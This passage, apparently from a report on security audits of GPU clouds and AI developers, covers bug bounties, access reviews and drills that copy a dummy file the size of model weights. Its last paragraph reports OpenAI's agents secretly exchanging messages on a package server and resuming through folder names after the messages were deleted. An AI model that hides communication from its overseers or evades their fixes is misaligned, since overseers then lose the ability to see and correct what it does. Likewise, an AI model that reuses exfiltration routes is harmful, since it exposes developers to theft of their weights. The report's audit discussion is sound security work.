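At a GPU cloud, the rater can open two accounts and try to access one from the other, which avoids exposing real customers' data. But doing this without permission may break the provider's rules or the law. Nanos and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle publish safe-harbour terms, which protect researchers who follow the rules from legal action. They know of only one newer GPU cloud, Together, that runs a paid bug bounty. The others offer at most a contact address for reports.

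A customer account also doesn't show everything. SemiAnalysis interviews providers about matters such as how they manage firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. A rater would need access to the provider's own records to check the answers.

An AI developer would have to let inspectors see much more sensitive information. The inspectors could check whether each employee and contractor with access to the weights still needs it. As in a SOC 2 audit, automatically checking everyone would be better than checking a random sample.

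The inspectors could also test whether anyone would notice a theft, for example by trying to copy a worthless file as large as the model weights out of the protected system. Only a few senior people would know in advance. A successful copy would reveal a weakness without risking the real weights. The developer would have to trust the inspectors, though, because anyone who learns how to get the file out could use the same method to steal the model.

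One test would not be enough, because a weakness can return soon after a repair. In the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages on a server that supplied software packages. Nanos and colleagues write that OpenAI found this on 4 July 2026, fixed the flaws and deleted the messages. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages there again, this time through folder names. An inspector who visited only on 5 July would probably have recorded the problem as solved.
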